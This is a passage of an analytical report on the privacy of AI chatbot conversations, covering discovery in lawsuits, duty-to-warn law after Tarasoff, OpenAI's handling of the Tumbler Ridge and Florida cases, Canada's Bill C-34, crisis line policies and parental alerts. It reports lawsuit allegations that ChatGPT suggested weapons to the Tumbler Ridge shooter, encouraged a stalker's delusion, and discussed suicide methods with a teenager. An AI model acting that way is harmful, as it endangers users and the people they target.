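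A lawyer can often avoid that question by asking the user instead. In civil discovery, the stage when each side must hand over relevant evidence, a request can cover whole phones and computers. A Michigan company sued a tire salesman who had left for a rival, and the salesman's lawyer volunteered a complete search of his devices to show openness. The company found that he had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could still retrieve an email he had deleted. In August 2026, a judge ordered him to pay some of the company's legal fees after finding compelling evidence that he had deliberately withheld information.

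The most troubling case in the review involves a boy whom court filings call R.K.C. In 2023 he sued Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that their apps had caused him years of addiction and mental health problems. The next year, at 14, he told ChatGPT that his father had talked about a million-dollar settlement and wondered what would make him happy if that didn't. He asked the chatbot what his father meant. The companies' lawyers put this and other intimate conversations into the public record.

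R.K.C. made his mental health an issue by suing, so the companies had a legitimate reason to look for other explanations of his distress. That can justify giving the chats to their experts. It is much harder to see why the public needed to read a child's question about his father, which the lawyers could have filed under seal. His own lawyer said the chats had "no bearing" on how the case ended. R.K.C. settled with three of the companies and dropped his claim against Meta, partly out of concern about whether he could endure a trial lasting weeks.

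The woman could face something similar if she sued her husband over the violence or fought him for custody. His lawyers could ask her for any relevant chats still in her account, and an AI company's promise to keep outsiders away from its servers wouldn't help her.

### Government requests for OpenAI's data

OpenAI publishes figures on requests from police and other government agencies. The latest figures are on its *Trust & transparency* page, and earlier ones are in its half-yearly reports.

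| Period | Requests for data other than content | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts, compared with 17 in the same months of 2024. It provided data for only one of the ten emergency requests it received. Anthropic received two requests for content in the second half of 2025, covering eight accounts, and provided data for both.

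The numbers are growing quickly but remain tiny. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so governments obtained content from fewer than one account in nine million. But the figures cover only government requests to the company, not private lawsuits or searches of people's own devices, so they would not include the Missouri student or the Michigan salesman. It is therefore hard to judge the risk to someone in a divorce from a low count of government requests.

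### A human therapist's transcripts

Choosing a human therapist does not remove the risk if the service keeps a full transcript. Talkspace is an American company whose patients mostly exchange text messages with licensed therapists. In *What’s Happening With All Your Therapy App Messages?*, the journalist Annie Gilbertson told Hepburn about a nurse practitioner who had used Talkspace through her employer, a hospital system in Kansas. It dismissed her when she was nearly nine months pregnant, and she sued for discrimination. The hospital system's lawyers subpoenaed her records, including the messages, and used them against her.

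Talkspace denies releasing the transcripts and maintains that the law lets it keep them private even under subpoena. Its lawyer told Gilbertson that only the patient could have accessed them at the time, which suggests that she or her lawyer retrieved them from her account to comply. If so, her employer could read her therapy messages without Talkspace breaking its promise of confidentiality.

Therapist-patient privilege may not have helped her, because her therapist was due to testify on her behalf. But ordinary therapy would have left much less to hand over. A therapist who meets patients in an office typically writes a few vague sentences about each session, whereas Talkspace had kept the patient's own words. Her therapist told Gilbertson that she was shocked by how much the employer's lawyers had.

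A chatbot's history is at least as detailed, and the woman has good reason to delete it. While the preservation order was in effect, deleting a chat still removed it from the user's account immediately, so her husband would not find it there if he opened the account.

But if she is in a lawsuit or expects one, she may have a legal duty to keep relevant chats, and a judge could penalize her for deleting them. A chat in which she described an assault on the night it happened might also help her case. She could ask a lawyer or an advocate how to save a copy where her husband won't find it.

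### A deletion promise that would have stayed true

"We permanently delete your chats within 30 days" was untrue for most personal accounts between May and September 2025. OpenAI could instead have put these words beside the delete button in 2022 and never had to change them:

> Deleting this chat removes it from your account now. We normally erase our own copy within 30 days, but a lawsuit, a law or a security problem can make us keep it longer. Deleting it here won't erase copies that other people already have.

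"Lawsuit" is better than "court order" here because OpenAI kept some chats after the May order no longer required it to. The last sentence covers both screenshots and chats that the company has already given to someone else's lawyers.

A general warning is easy to ignore, so while the order was in force OpenAI should also have added a notice that said, "Because of a lawsuit, we may currently keep deleted and temporary chats for more than 30 days." The word "may" would have kept the notice true even if, as the publishers allege, the company was still deleting some of those chats.

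If the woman asks whether deleting the chat will make it disappear, the assistant could answer, "It will disappear from your chat history, but I can't promise that the company's copy will be gone. If you have a court case or expect one, I'd suggest talking to a lawyer before you delete anything."

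## Threats against others and reports to the police

An AI company can also go to the police without a court order if it believes a user is about to hurt someone. Therapists have faced the same choice for half a century. The case that shaped their duty began with a man's threat against a young woman who had rejected him.

### The Tarasoff case

In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a girl when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name Tatiana Tarasoff, but she was easy to identify. The psychologist, Lawrence Moore, asked the campus police to help commit him to a mental hospital. Officers detained Poddar, found him rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. The head of psychiatry then ordered the staff to take no further steps to commit him.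 Nobody had warned Tarasoff or her parents when Poddar killed her on October 27.

That is the account her parents gave when they sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California let their case against the therapists go ahead, without deciding whether the therapists had been negligent. It held that a therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Lawyers often call this a duty to warn, but depending on the case, the therapist may have to tell the victim, call the police or do something else. Moore had called the police, and the court still allowed the parents to argue that this was not enough.

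The American Psychiatric Association told the court that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court replied that unnecessary warnings are "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they may save, and that a warning, unlike commitment, does not confine the patient. But it told therapists not to reveal threats routinely, because patients carry out few of them, and to protect the patient's privacy as far as possible when disclosing one.

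The duty depends on a special relationship. American law generally doesn't require people to control someone else or to warn that person's victims, but the court found that treating a patient creates an exception. The campus police had no such relationship with Poddar or Tatiana, so they owed her no warning, even though they knew about the threat. An AI company falls somewhere between the therapist and the police. It may have months of a user's most private thoughts, as a therapist does, but it has not agreed to treat him.

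State laws vary. By one count, 33 states require therapists to act, 11 only permit disclosure and 6 offer no guidance. A 2002 count put the figures at 27, 9 and 13. The counts differ partly because courts in some states have said they would follow *Tarasoff* but have not yet had a suitable case. California passed a law that limits therapists' liability if they take specified steps. In 1998, *Management of Threats of Violence Under California's Duty-to-Protect Statute* described these steps as making reasonable efforts to warn the victim and also notify the local police.

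### Kipnis's argument for a promise without exceptions

The philosopher Kenneth Kipnis argues in *In Defense of Absolute Confidentiality* (2003) that a duty to report makes victims less safe. He says a doctor who would report a threat has to tell patients so in advance, because a promise with hidden exceptions is a fraud. Patients who don't mind the warning would probably have given permission for a report anyway, so the exception adds nothing. Those who do mind will keep quiet, so the doctor never learns about the threat and can't report it or do anything else about it.

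If the doctor promised complete confidentiality, some of those silent patients would talk. The doctor could try to persuade them to give up a gun, take medication or go into the hospital. Kipnis accepts that persuasion will sometimes fail and that the doctor will then have to let someone get hurt when a phone call might have prevented it. He thinks the doctor does nothing wrong in such a case, because the profession as a whole prevents more harm this way. He limits the argument to adults who seek treatment themselves.

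Some evidence supports him. Edwards (2014) used differences in when and how states adopted duty-to-warn laws, and found that mandatory laws raised the homicide rate by 5%. That is a surprisingly large effect for a rule that directly affects only therapists and their patients. The estimate also depends on how each state's law is classified, and researchers disagree about that. The study is a good reason to doubt that mandatory warnings save many lives, but it doesn't settle whether more lives would be saved if therapists kept threats confidential.

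Other ethicists have questioned how widely the argument applies. Berg, in *A Qualified Defense of Legal Disclosure Requirements*, agrees with parts of it but is not certain it extends beyond the scenario Kipnis chose. Duncan and Newson (2006), in *Clinical Genetics and the Problem With Unqualified Confidentiality*, find it persuasive but see difficulties in applying it to genetics, where one patient's test result can reveal a danger to relatives.

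A more basic problem is that people don't always decide what to disclose so carefully. A man may have forgotten the warning, or he may be drunk, or half hoping that someone will stop him. He may also have been willing to accept a report when he started therapy but refuse permission once he is angry. In these cases an exception can protect the victim, while under Kipnis's rule the doctor can only try to persuade him. Whether the exception is worth having depends on how many such people there are compared with those who would stay silent if warned.

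The argument is weaker for chatbots because it relies on what a doctor can do after learning of a threat. A chatbot can urge a man to leave his gun with a friend, but it can't check that he did, change his medication or admit him to a hospital. Keeping his secret therefore does less to protect his intended victim than it would if he had told a doctor.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence. Some of them saw "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and recommended telling the Canadian police. The company's leaders decided that the conversations did not meet its threshold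 for reporting, a credible and imminent threat, and OpenAI banned the account without telling anyone.

Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police named the killer. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, and an education assistant and five children at the local secondary school. Another 27 people were injured. Van Rootselaar died by suicide at the school.

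Banning someone without reporting them is arguably the worst of the available choices. It alerts the user that the company has noticed, makes later conversations harder to connect with earlier ones, and gives nobody else a chance to intervene. OpenAI could have left the account open and watched it if it was confident that there was no danger. Otherwise, the ban did little to protect anyone in Tumbler Ridge.

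The Canadian government summoned OpenAI's executives in late February. Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, told federal ministers in a letter that OpenAI had lowered its threshold for reporting users to the police, so that a user no longer had to discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack before the company would consider a report. OpenAI had also brought in mental health and behavioral experts to help assess cases, and set up a direct contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. O'Leary wrote that under the new policy the company would have referred Van Rootselaar's conversations to the police.

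Sam Altman wrote in an April 23 letter to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

The mother of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived with a severe brain injury, had sued OpenAI in March. Besides the failure to report, her lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT helped plan the attack by suggesting types of weapons and describing earlier massacres. The province also sued OpenAI, in California, in September. *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* (Owen, 2026) quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy."

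A report to the police could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but *Tarasoff* is a reason for caution about any stronger claim. Moore called the police about Poddar, and the officers talked to him, believed him and left. In Tumbler Ridge, the police would have had eight months to act but perhaps no named target. They might have found a gun or got her into treatment, or they might have only talked to her once and left. Reporting can still be justified without certainty that it would work. The employees who wanted to call the police had read the conversations, and a call would have given the police a chance to intervene.

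OpenAI has also refused to give the province the chat history, Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, citing the attorney general's announcement of the lawsuit. A company can report an emergency on its own initiative and still insist on a formal legal demand from anyone who later asks for the records. But without the chat history, the public cannot yet judge how obvious the danger was in June 2025.

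### The Florida stalking case

OpenAI did report threats in a Florida case. According to a police affidavit described by Waldvogel and De Vynck, Darren Zhou began telling ChatGPT in March 2026 that he planned to rape and murder his former girlfriend. He described waiting by her car to shoot her when she came back from volleyball practice. OpenAI contacted the FBI, which notified the police in Palm Beach County in May.

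The police used the information to identify the woman. They found that Zhou had been sending her anonymous texts since the breakup, including "Cant wait to smell you". They arrested him that month, and prosecutors charged him with stalking and making electronic threats. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation, including two years of electronic monitoring, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*.

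It is hard to argue that OpenAI should have kept Zhou's secret. His former girlfriend could not know what he was typing, so she couldn't move, change her routine or ask a judge for protection. Bok's view that the case for secrecy is much weaker when it shields violence fits his case closely. The report also led the police to texts he had sent her, so they did not have to rely only on what he told a chatbot.

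The case is less reassuring because the local police heard about Zhou too late to have stopped him if he had meant his threats literally. He had told ChatGPT, "I will kill her by the end of this month", and the police heard about him in May, about two months after the threats began. The case also provides little evidence about the lowered threshold. Zhou described a target, a weapon, a place and a time, so OpenAI's older rule would have covered him too. Van Rootselaar's case was harder because some of that detail may have been missing.

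OpenAI made another report this year about a man in Brazil who told ChatGPT that he wanted to hire someone to kill him and his eight-year-old son. The FBI passed the information to the Brazilian authorities, who arrested him.

### Why most alarms would be false

These successes involve a few people among an enormous number of users, and even an accurate search for rare events can flag far more innocent people than dangerous ones. Suppose an assistant has 1.2 billion users and one in a million of them is planning violence. Its filter catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. These rates are invented, and the filter is probably better than any real one.

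Suppose 1,200 people out of 1.2 billion are planning violence, and a filter catches 1,188 of them. It also flags 0.1% of everyone else, or 1.2 million people, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If every alarm went to the police, they would struggle to find the real threats among the false ones, so people have to check the alarms first.

Now suppose that human reviewers recognize 90% of the planners and correctly clear 99% of the others.

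| | People planning violence | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,200 | About 1.2 billion |
| Flagged by the filter | 1,188 | About 1.2 million |
| Reported to police after review | About 1,070 | About 12,000 |

Review reduces the number of false alarms for each real one from a thousand to about eleven. But the company still reports 12,000 people who were not planning anything and misses about 130 who were. For half of its reports to be right, the reviewers could wrongly pass on only about one in 1,100 false alarms.

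If each check took five minutes, reviewing every alarm once would take 100,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 50 people. A company with OpenAI's resources could afford that. Users' loss of privacy is harder to accept, because strangers would read the conversations of 1.2 million people who had no violent plans.

The court in *Tarasoff* accepted that some warnings would be unnecessary, and someone might likewise accept eleven needless police visits to stop one murder. In practice, stopping one murder would take more needless visits than that, because some people who plan a murder would never have acted and the police would fail to stop some of those who would. The court was also thinking of a therapist who knows the patient and can ask more questions before deciding, whereas a reviewer usually has only a transcript.

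If the threshold is lowered so that a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time, reviewers will report more people like Van Rootselaar. They will also report more people who are writing a thriller, quoting a song or describing what they would like to do to a former boss.

### What human review adds, and what it costs survivors

A reviewer can understand context that a filter misses. Suppose the woman whose husband hits her writes, "Some nights I lie there and think about killing him while he sleeps." On its own, this sentence looks like a threat against a specific person at a particular time. Someone who reads the previous twenty messages would see a frightened woman who has asked about shelters and has never mentioned a plan.

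But the reviewer can see this only by reading the rest of the conversation, including the parts about her injuries, her children and where her sister lives, so a more careful review is also more intrusive. A company can reduce the intrusion by hiding her name and location until a reviewer decides that the danger is real, but someone still has to read her story to assess her message fairly.

If the reviewer mistakenly reports her to the police, the consequences may be worse for her than for most people. Officers could come to the house and ask about a threat against her husband in front of him. He would learn that she has been talking to an assistant about him, and what she said. He might punish her for it that night and later use it against her in a custody case. A man reported for writing the same sentence in a detective story would probably face only an embarrassing conversation.

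Reviewers also make the opposite mistake. A woman who sued as Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI's system deactivated her stalker's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a human team restored it the next day. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that, according to the lawsuit, the account included a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and logs naming people he was targeting. Doe then reported him to OpenAI in November 2025. She says the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing more. IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* reports that the man was arrested in January 2026 and faced felony charges that included communicating bomb threats.

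If Doe's account is accurate, this was a worse failure than missing a vague message among millions, because a victim had come forward with evidence and a name. A report like hers is also much more likely to be right than an alarm from a filter. Companies could quickly pass such reports to a trained person and tell the sender what they decided. This would help people in danger without anyone having to search more conversations.

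The assistant can help separate anger from intent. When the woman writes about killing her husband, it could ask whether she is thinking of actually doing it and whether she is safe tonight. Many people would answer honestly, which would give a reviewer more information, though Zhou might have lied. OpenAI's outside experts could also include domestic violence advocates, who know how survivors talk about revenge.

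When a user repeats her husband's threat, such as "He says he'll shoot me if I leave," the danger may be real and immediate, but she is the one in danger. Zhou's former girlfriend could not decide what to do about his plan because she didn't know about it, and OpenAI's report led the police to her. The wife already knows about the threat, so a company could report threats its users make and still let her decide whether to report her husband's, as a VAWA program would.

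### What the companies' rules say

According to an April 2026 blog post by OpenAI, its software flags a conversation, and if a human reviewer finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI reports the user to the police. The company treats suicidal users differently.

OpenAI's leaders applied a test of credible and imminent threats in June 2025 and decided not to report Van Rootselaar. O'Leary says that the company would now report the same conversations. OpenAI changed how much detail it needs before it considers a threat serious enough to report, and users could not learn that from the published phrase.

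Anthropic's clause on preventing serious harm doesn't require the harm to be imminent, so it could cover more cases than OpenAI's rule. But the clause only permits Anthropic to act, while OpenAI describes something it does. Google's privacy policy, which covers all its services, has also long permitted the company to share personal information to protect the safety of its users or the public, where the law allows.

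US law largely leaves companies to decide whether to report threats. Even if the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it allows but doesn't require a company to give the government a conversation when the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury makes disclosure necessary. The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge may show whether courts will impose a duty like the one in *Tarasoff*.

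These rules appear in a blog post, a letter to ministers and privacy policies, which users don't see as they type a threat. Waldvogel and De Vynck mention no warning to Zhou before OpenAI contacted the FBI. A therapist who follows the ethical practice Kipnis describes would have explained this exception to confidentiality at the first appointment.

Companies may worry, as Kipnis would predict, that a notice in the chat would silence the people they want to find, and it probably would silence some. But careful planners already know from news reports about Zhou that OpenAI may call the police. The people most likely to be surprised are those who never thought of themselves as dangerous, such as a teenager venting about school or a woman imagining revenge on her husband. Keeping quiet about the rule therefore misleads many harmless users to catch the few dangerous ones who haven't heard of it.

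A short notice before the first conversation would be enough: "If you seem to be planning to hurt someone, our staff may read your chat and may contact the police." The assistant could repeat it when someone asks for a promise of secrecy. It should not wait until someone has made a detailed threat, because by then the warning is too late to inform the user's choice and may only encourage a dangerous person to move to another service.

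### Canada's Bill C-34

When Altman apologized, no Canadian law required an AI company to report a threat. On June 10, 2026, the government introduced Bill C-34, which covers AI chatbots as well as social media. According to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, chatbot companies would have to take emergency measures in a crisis and publish plans showing how they meet their duties. If a user talked about harming someone, for example, the chatbot would have to direct the user to appropriate human help.

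The bill would not require a company to call the police. McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that a company would have to describe any procedure it has for alerting the police to a risk of death or serious injury, and publish how often it uses that procedure. A company with no procedure could apparently comply by saying so. The new Digital Safety Commission could also issue guidance on when to contact the police, according to GALA's *New Digital Safety Regime Raises the Bar for Social Media Platforms*. Companies that break the law could face penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and more for criminal offenses.

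British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but thought it fell short of what the province had wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The Epoch Times' opinion article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* raises the opposite concern. It argues that the bill exposes users to police review, and that the "crisis intervention services" to which chatbots must refer people might include the RCMP.

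A company that fears a penalty or another lawsuit has a strong reason to report too much, since the public hears about a killer it failed to report but rarely about a needless police visit to someone's home. A law requiring reports would make this worse unless it also set a clear threshold. Before lawmakers pass one, they could sensibly require companies to publish their reporting rules and how many people they report. This would be more useful if companies also had to publish how many reports turned out to be mistaken, which the police would have to tell them.

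Parliament has not passed the bill. Law professor Michael Geist wrote in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) that a House of Commons committee had planned at least 16 hours of hearings starting in mid-November. MediaPolicy.ca reported in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) that only one day of public testimony remained by December 5, and that the committee expected to consider amendments in the new year. Much of the debate has been about the bill's ban on social media accounts for children under 16.

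OpenAI publishes how often governments ask for its users' data, but it declined to tell the Washington Post how often it has reported users to the police.

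## Suicidal users and calling for help without consent

When a suicidal man asks an assistant to keep his secret, only his own life is in danger, so a company has less reason to override him than if he had threatened his wife. But he may not be thinking clearly right now, and if he dies he can't reconsider. Human crisis lines disagree about intervention without consent, which means sending police or medics, or alerting a relative, when the person at risk hasn't agreed. OpenAI now alerts relatives in some cases, so the disagreement now extends to AI assistants.

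### The 988 Lifeline's policy on imminent risk

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, the main American crisis line, is a network of more than 200 independent centers that people can call, text or message online. *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report from Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes the lifeline's support as "free and confidential".

That confidentiality has an exception. The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counselors to ask about suicide in every conversation and to assess the safety of anyone who has thought about it in the past few days. If a counselor decides that someone is at imminent risk, she must try to agree with him on the least invasive plan that will keep him safe, such as having a friend stay with him or accepting a visit from a mobile crisis team. If he can't or won't take part in such a plan, or has already begun an attempt,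 she must ask for emergency services "with or without" his consent. The center must then confirm that they reached him, and a supervisor reviews the decision.

The decision to call for help without consent depends heavily on how a counselor judges "imminent risk". In *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), the research director of the nonprofit that runs the network explains that a counselor must believe the person is likely to seriously harm or kill himself without intervention. He accepts that two counselors may judge the same caller differently. He also quotes an earlier author who called predictions of imminent suicide "illusory" because the risk can change from minute to minute. In a 2007 sample of four centers, one sent emergency services in response to 0.5% of calls and another in response to 8.5%. Those figures are old, and the centers may have had different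 callers, but such a wide gap suggests that whether emergency services were sent depended partly on who answered.

### How often 988 sends emergency services

The 988 Lifeline says on its website, in *Does Vibrant use police intervention for callers, texters and chatters*, that fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services and that callers consent to over half of these dispatches. Drapeau's data come from centers that reported their calls between late 2019 and 2023, excluding the national backup centers.

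| Outcome | Calls | Share of all calls |
|---|---|---|
| All calls answered | 1,968,317 | 100% |
| Help sent with the caller's consent | 16,779 | 0.9% |
| Help sent without consent | 16,402 | 0.8% |
| Help sent, but nobody could find the person | 5,578 | 0.3% |

The centers did not record whether the people in the last row had consented, so the share of dispatches that callers agreed to, just over half, excludes those cases. The data also cover only phone calls, and the centers reported them inconsistently.

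About one call in 120 ended with help the caller had not agreed to. That rate can reassure most callers, but it should not reassure a man who intends to die tonight, because he belongs to a much smaller group. The centers recorded 66,209 calls from people at imminent risk, and the number of dispatches without consent was about a quarter of that. The comparison is rough because centers counted the two separately. Still, an assistant that quotes the 2% figure to encourage him to call 988 would mislead him about his own chances.

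He might also wrongly assume that 988 can find him. Since September 2024, the network has used callers' approximate location to connect them to a nearby center. It routes texts by area code, which it plans to change by April 2027, and online chats by the zip code the person enters. According to the 988 Lifeline, counselors cannot trace anyone the way 911 can. If a caller won't give his location, they pass his phone number or IP address to 911, but these often point to the wrong place. The 988 Lifeline says pinpoint location is "not under active consideration", and the privacy group EPIC has urged regulators to prohibit it for 988 so that people feel comfortable calling. The lack of precise location protects callers who fear the police, but it can also leave an ambulance searching for someone who has collapsed. In the table above, responders could not find the person in one dispatch out of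 seven.

### What Trans Lifeline, Samaritans and Childline promise

Trans Lifeline, an American hotline run by and for trans people, refuses to send help to callers who haven't asked for it. Its *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* reports that one of callers' most common questions is "Are you going to call someone if I tell you how I'm feeling?", to which the answer is usually no.

Samaritans, which answers calls in the UK and Ireland, takes a position between those of the two American hotlines. According to its *Contact a Samaritan*, it will call an ambulance if a caller seems unable to make rational decisions. It seems that an adult who is suicidal but still reasoning clearly keeps the right to refuse one.

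Childline, a British service for children and teenagers, has a wider exception. It tells children in *Our confidentiality promise* that it may act if it believes their life is in danger, now or in the future.

| | When it may act without the person's consent | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| 988 Lifeline | An attempt in progress, or imminent risk with no agreed plan; imminent harm to others | Phone number or IP address |
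| Trans Lifeline | Credible threats of violence to others; child abuse reporting laws | No caller ID, tracing or geolocation |
| Samaritans | A caller who seems incapable of rational decisions; harm to a child or an adult at risk; serious threats to others; terrorism, bomb warnings and threats to life; court orders and other legal duties; abuse of volunteers or of the service | Volunteers see no phone number or email address |
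| Childline | Danger to anyone's life; serious harm to someone else; abuse by a person of trust who could hurt other children; another child who cannot tell anyone; legal duties | Phone number or IP address |

Trans Lifeline's promise is unusually believable because the organization has given up most of the means of breaking it. Its operators can't see callers' phone numbers, so they can't give them to the police. But the wording goes too far. Trans Lifeline's *Hotline* page offers "full anonymity and confidentiality" and says the line never breaks a caller's confidentiality "without your explicit request". Further down, the same page reserves the right to report threats and child abuse, so a caller who reads only the top could think the promise is absolute. Trans Lifeline also keeps recordings of calls for 90 days. It promises never to share them, but a court could override that promise.

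Childline is the best of the four at explaining what happens next. Before telling anyone else, it tries to talk to the child, including about who would be the best person to tell. If it can't do that in time, it sends a message to the child's account afterwards. Trans Lifeline's *Fact Sheet* alleges that most hotlines have policies forbidding staff to tell callers that help is on its way. Trans Lifeline campaigns against the practice, so it isn't neutral. But where the allegation is true, a caller could hang up believing that the conversation had stayed private and then have the police arrive.

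### Lives saved and callers lost

The 988 Lifeline (2024) argues that most suicidal people are ambivalent until the end, and that someone who contacts a suicide prevention service probably still is. It adds that extreme distress can keep people from seeing other ways out, and that psychosis, alcohol or drugs may further impair their judgment. On this view, sending help protects the part of the person that made the call. Samaritans assumes in its test that a suicidal caller can still be rational, but 988's argument makes that doubtful for many callers.

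The network also adopted its rules because counselors had once done too little. Drapeau describes a study in which researchers listened to calls at American crisis centers in 2003 and 2004 and heard 33 suicide attempts in progress. Counselors sent emergency services in only six, and in eight others the callers changed their minds. In a 2012 study of eight centers, emergency services went to 77% of attempts in progress. Drapeau doesn't report how many of the callers in either study survived.

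The network acknowledges many of the objections to its policy. It tells counselors that police officers are armed and sometimes injure or kill people in a mental health crisis, and that Black, disabled and LGBTQ people face particular risks. It warns that an unwanted visit can traumatize people, leave them with a hospital bill and deter them from seeking help again. It also mentions people with violent partners. If the woman whose husband hits her told 988 she wanted to die, officers might arrive while he was at home.

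Trans Lifeline adds that a visit can reveal to a young person's family that they are trans. In its 2015 survey of about 800 trans people, roughly 70% had never called a suicide hotline, and more than half of those said they would feel unsafe calling one in a crisis. Fear is common in the wider public too. Drapeau cites a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults in which 41% worried that using 988 would bring the police and 40% that they would be forced to go to a hospital.

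Neither side has shown that its policy saves more lives. The network gives no estimate of how many people its unwanted dispatches have saved, and Trans Lifeline reports "positive results" without figures. The poll and the survey show that people are afraid, but they don't measure how many would have called a line that promised never to intervene.

The case for sending help is strongest once an attempt has begun, because someone who is losing consciousness can't ask for an ambulance even if he now wants one. It is much weaker when a counselor is predicting what a conscious adult will do later. Such predictions are unreliable, and, as Kipnis argued about threats to others, a person who keeps talking can still be persuaded. But a hotline that promises never to intervene accepts that some callers will die during the call, and Trans Lifeline would be more honest if it told callers this as plainly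 as it tells them about the police.

### How OpenAI's alerts to parents work

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), published that September, announced a system for alerting parents.

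The system works only if a parent and a teenager have both agreed to link their accounts. When OpenAI's software finds signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of "specially trained people" reviews the situation. The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025) notes that the company did not specify who these people were. If the team sees signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out.

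The parent learns of a safety risk but gets no details of the conversation. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* confirms that parents cannot read their teenager's chats. This is a sensible compromise in an ordinary family, because a mother can talk to her son that evening without having read everything he wrote about her.

In September 2025, OpenAI was still deciding when to contact the police or other emergency services. Its example was an imminent threat to life when it could not reach a parent. Since July 2026, it has also told parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025).

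OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false alarms and thinks it is better to alert a parent than to stay silent. That is reasonable where a false alarm leads only to an awkward conversation.

### When the parent is the abuser

Suppose a 15-year-old boy writes, "My dad hits me and I don't want to be alive anymore." His father set up the linked account. If the reviewers follow the announced steps, they will tell the father that his son may be in danger. The alert won't mention the violence, but the father may guess what else the boy has been saying and demand to see his phone.

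The boy has no way to avoid his father's oversight without his father noticing. He can unlink the accounts, but OpenAI then notifies his father. He could delete the chat before his father looks, but by then his father has already learned from the alert that something is wrong.

Childline would treat him differently. Abuse by a parent is not on its list of exceptions, so it might keep the violence secret, but it could act if it thought his life was in danger or a younger sibling was also at risk. It would first try to ask him whom to tell. It names ambulance crews, the police, social services and other professionals as possible contacts, but not parents.

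OpenAI could borrow from this without giving up alerts. Its reviewers see the conversation, so they could withhold an alert when a teenager describes violence by the parent who would receive it. They would then need someone else to contact. When the accounts are linked, the teenager could name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counselor, and the parent shouldn't be able to see or change that choice. Some teenagers will falsely accuse a parent to avoid an alert, so a few parents will miss a warning they should have had. Sending that warning to the second adult reduces the harm in those cases.

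### Trusted Contact for adults

Adults who use ChatGPT can already choose someone for OpenAI to contact if they seem to be at serious risk of self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes this optional feature, which the company began to release in May 2026. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation. Reviewers then read the case, and if they share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short message asking them to check in. The message gives the general reason but no chat details.

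This is much closer to a release than anything else in the companies' terms. The user picks the recipient in advance, knows roughly what that person will learn, and can withdraw permission at any time. OpenAI also tells him about a possible alert before sending it, which gives him a chance to contact that person first. It lacks the time limit that a domestic violence program would require. A yearly reminder would help, since the user may be hiding from the person he chose within months.

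An abusive husband who knows his wife's passcode could also name himself as her contact and accept the invitation. OpenAI could reduce this risk by occasionally showing users who their contact is, in a place that reveals nothing about their chats.

The feature is not an emergency service, and it is far too slow for someone who has already taken steps to end their life. OpenAI aims to review cases in under an hour, and the contact may be asleep when the message arrives.

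OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe calling the police about a suicidal adult. ChatGPT encourages him to contact emergency services or a crisis line, and he and his contact decide what to do next. OpenAI's terms, like Anthropic's and Google's, allow the company to make a report to protect him but don't commit it to doing so. At Crisis Text Line, volunteers have clinical supervisors who can start an "Active Rescue" when they judge that a texter's life is at imminent risk.

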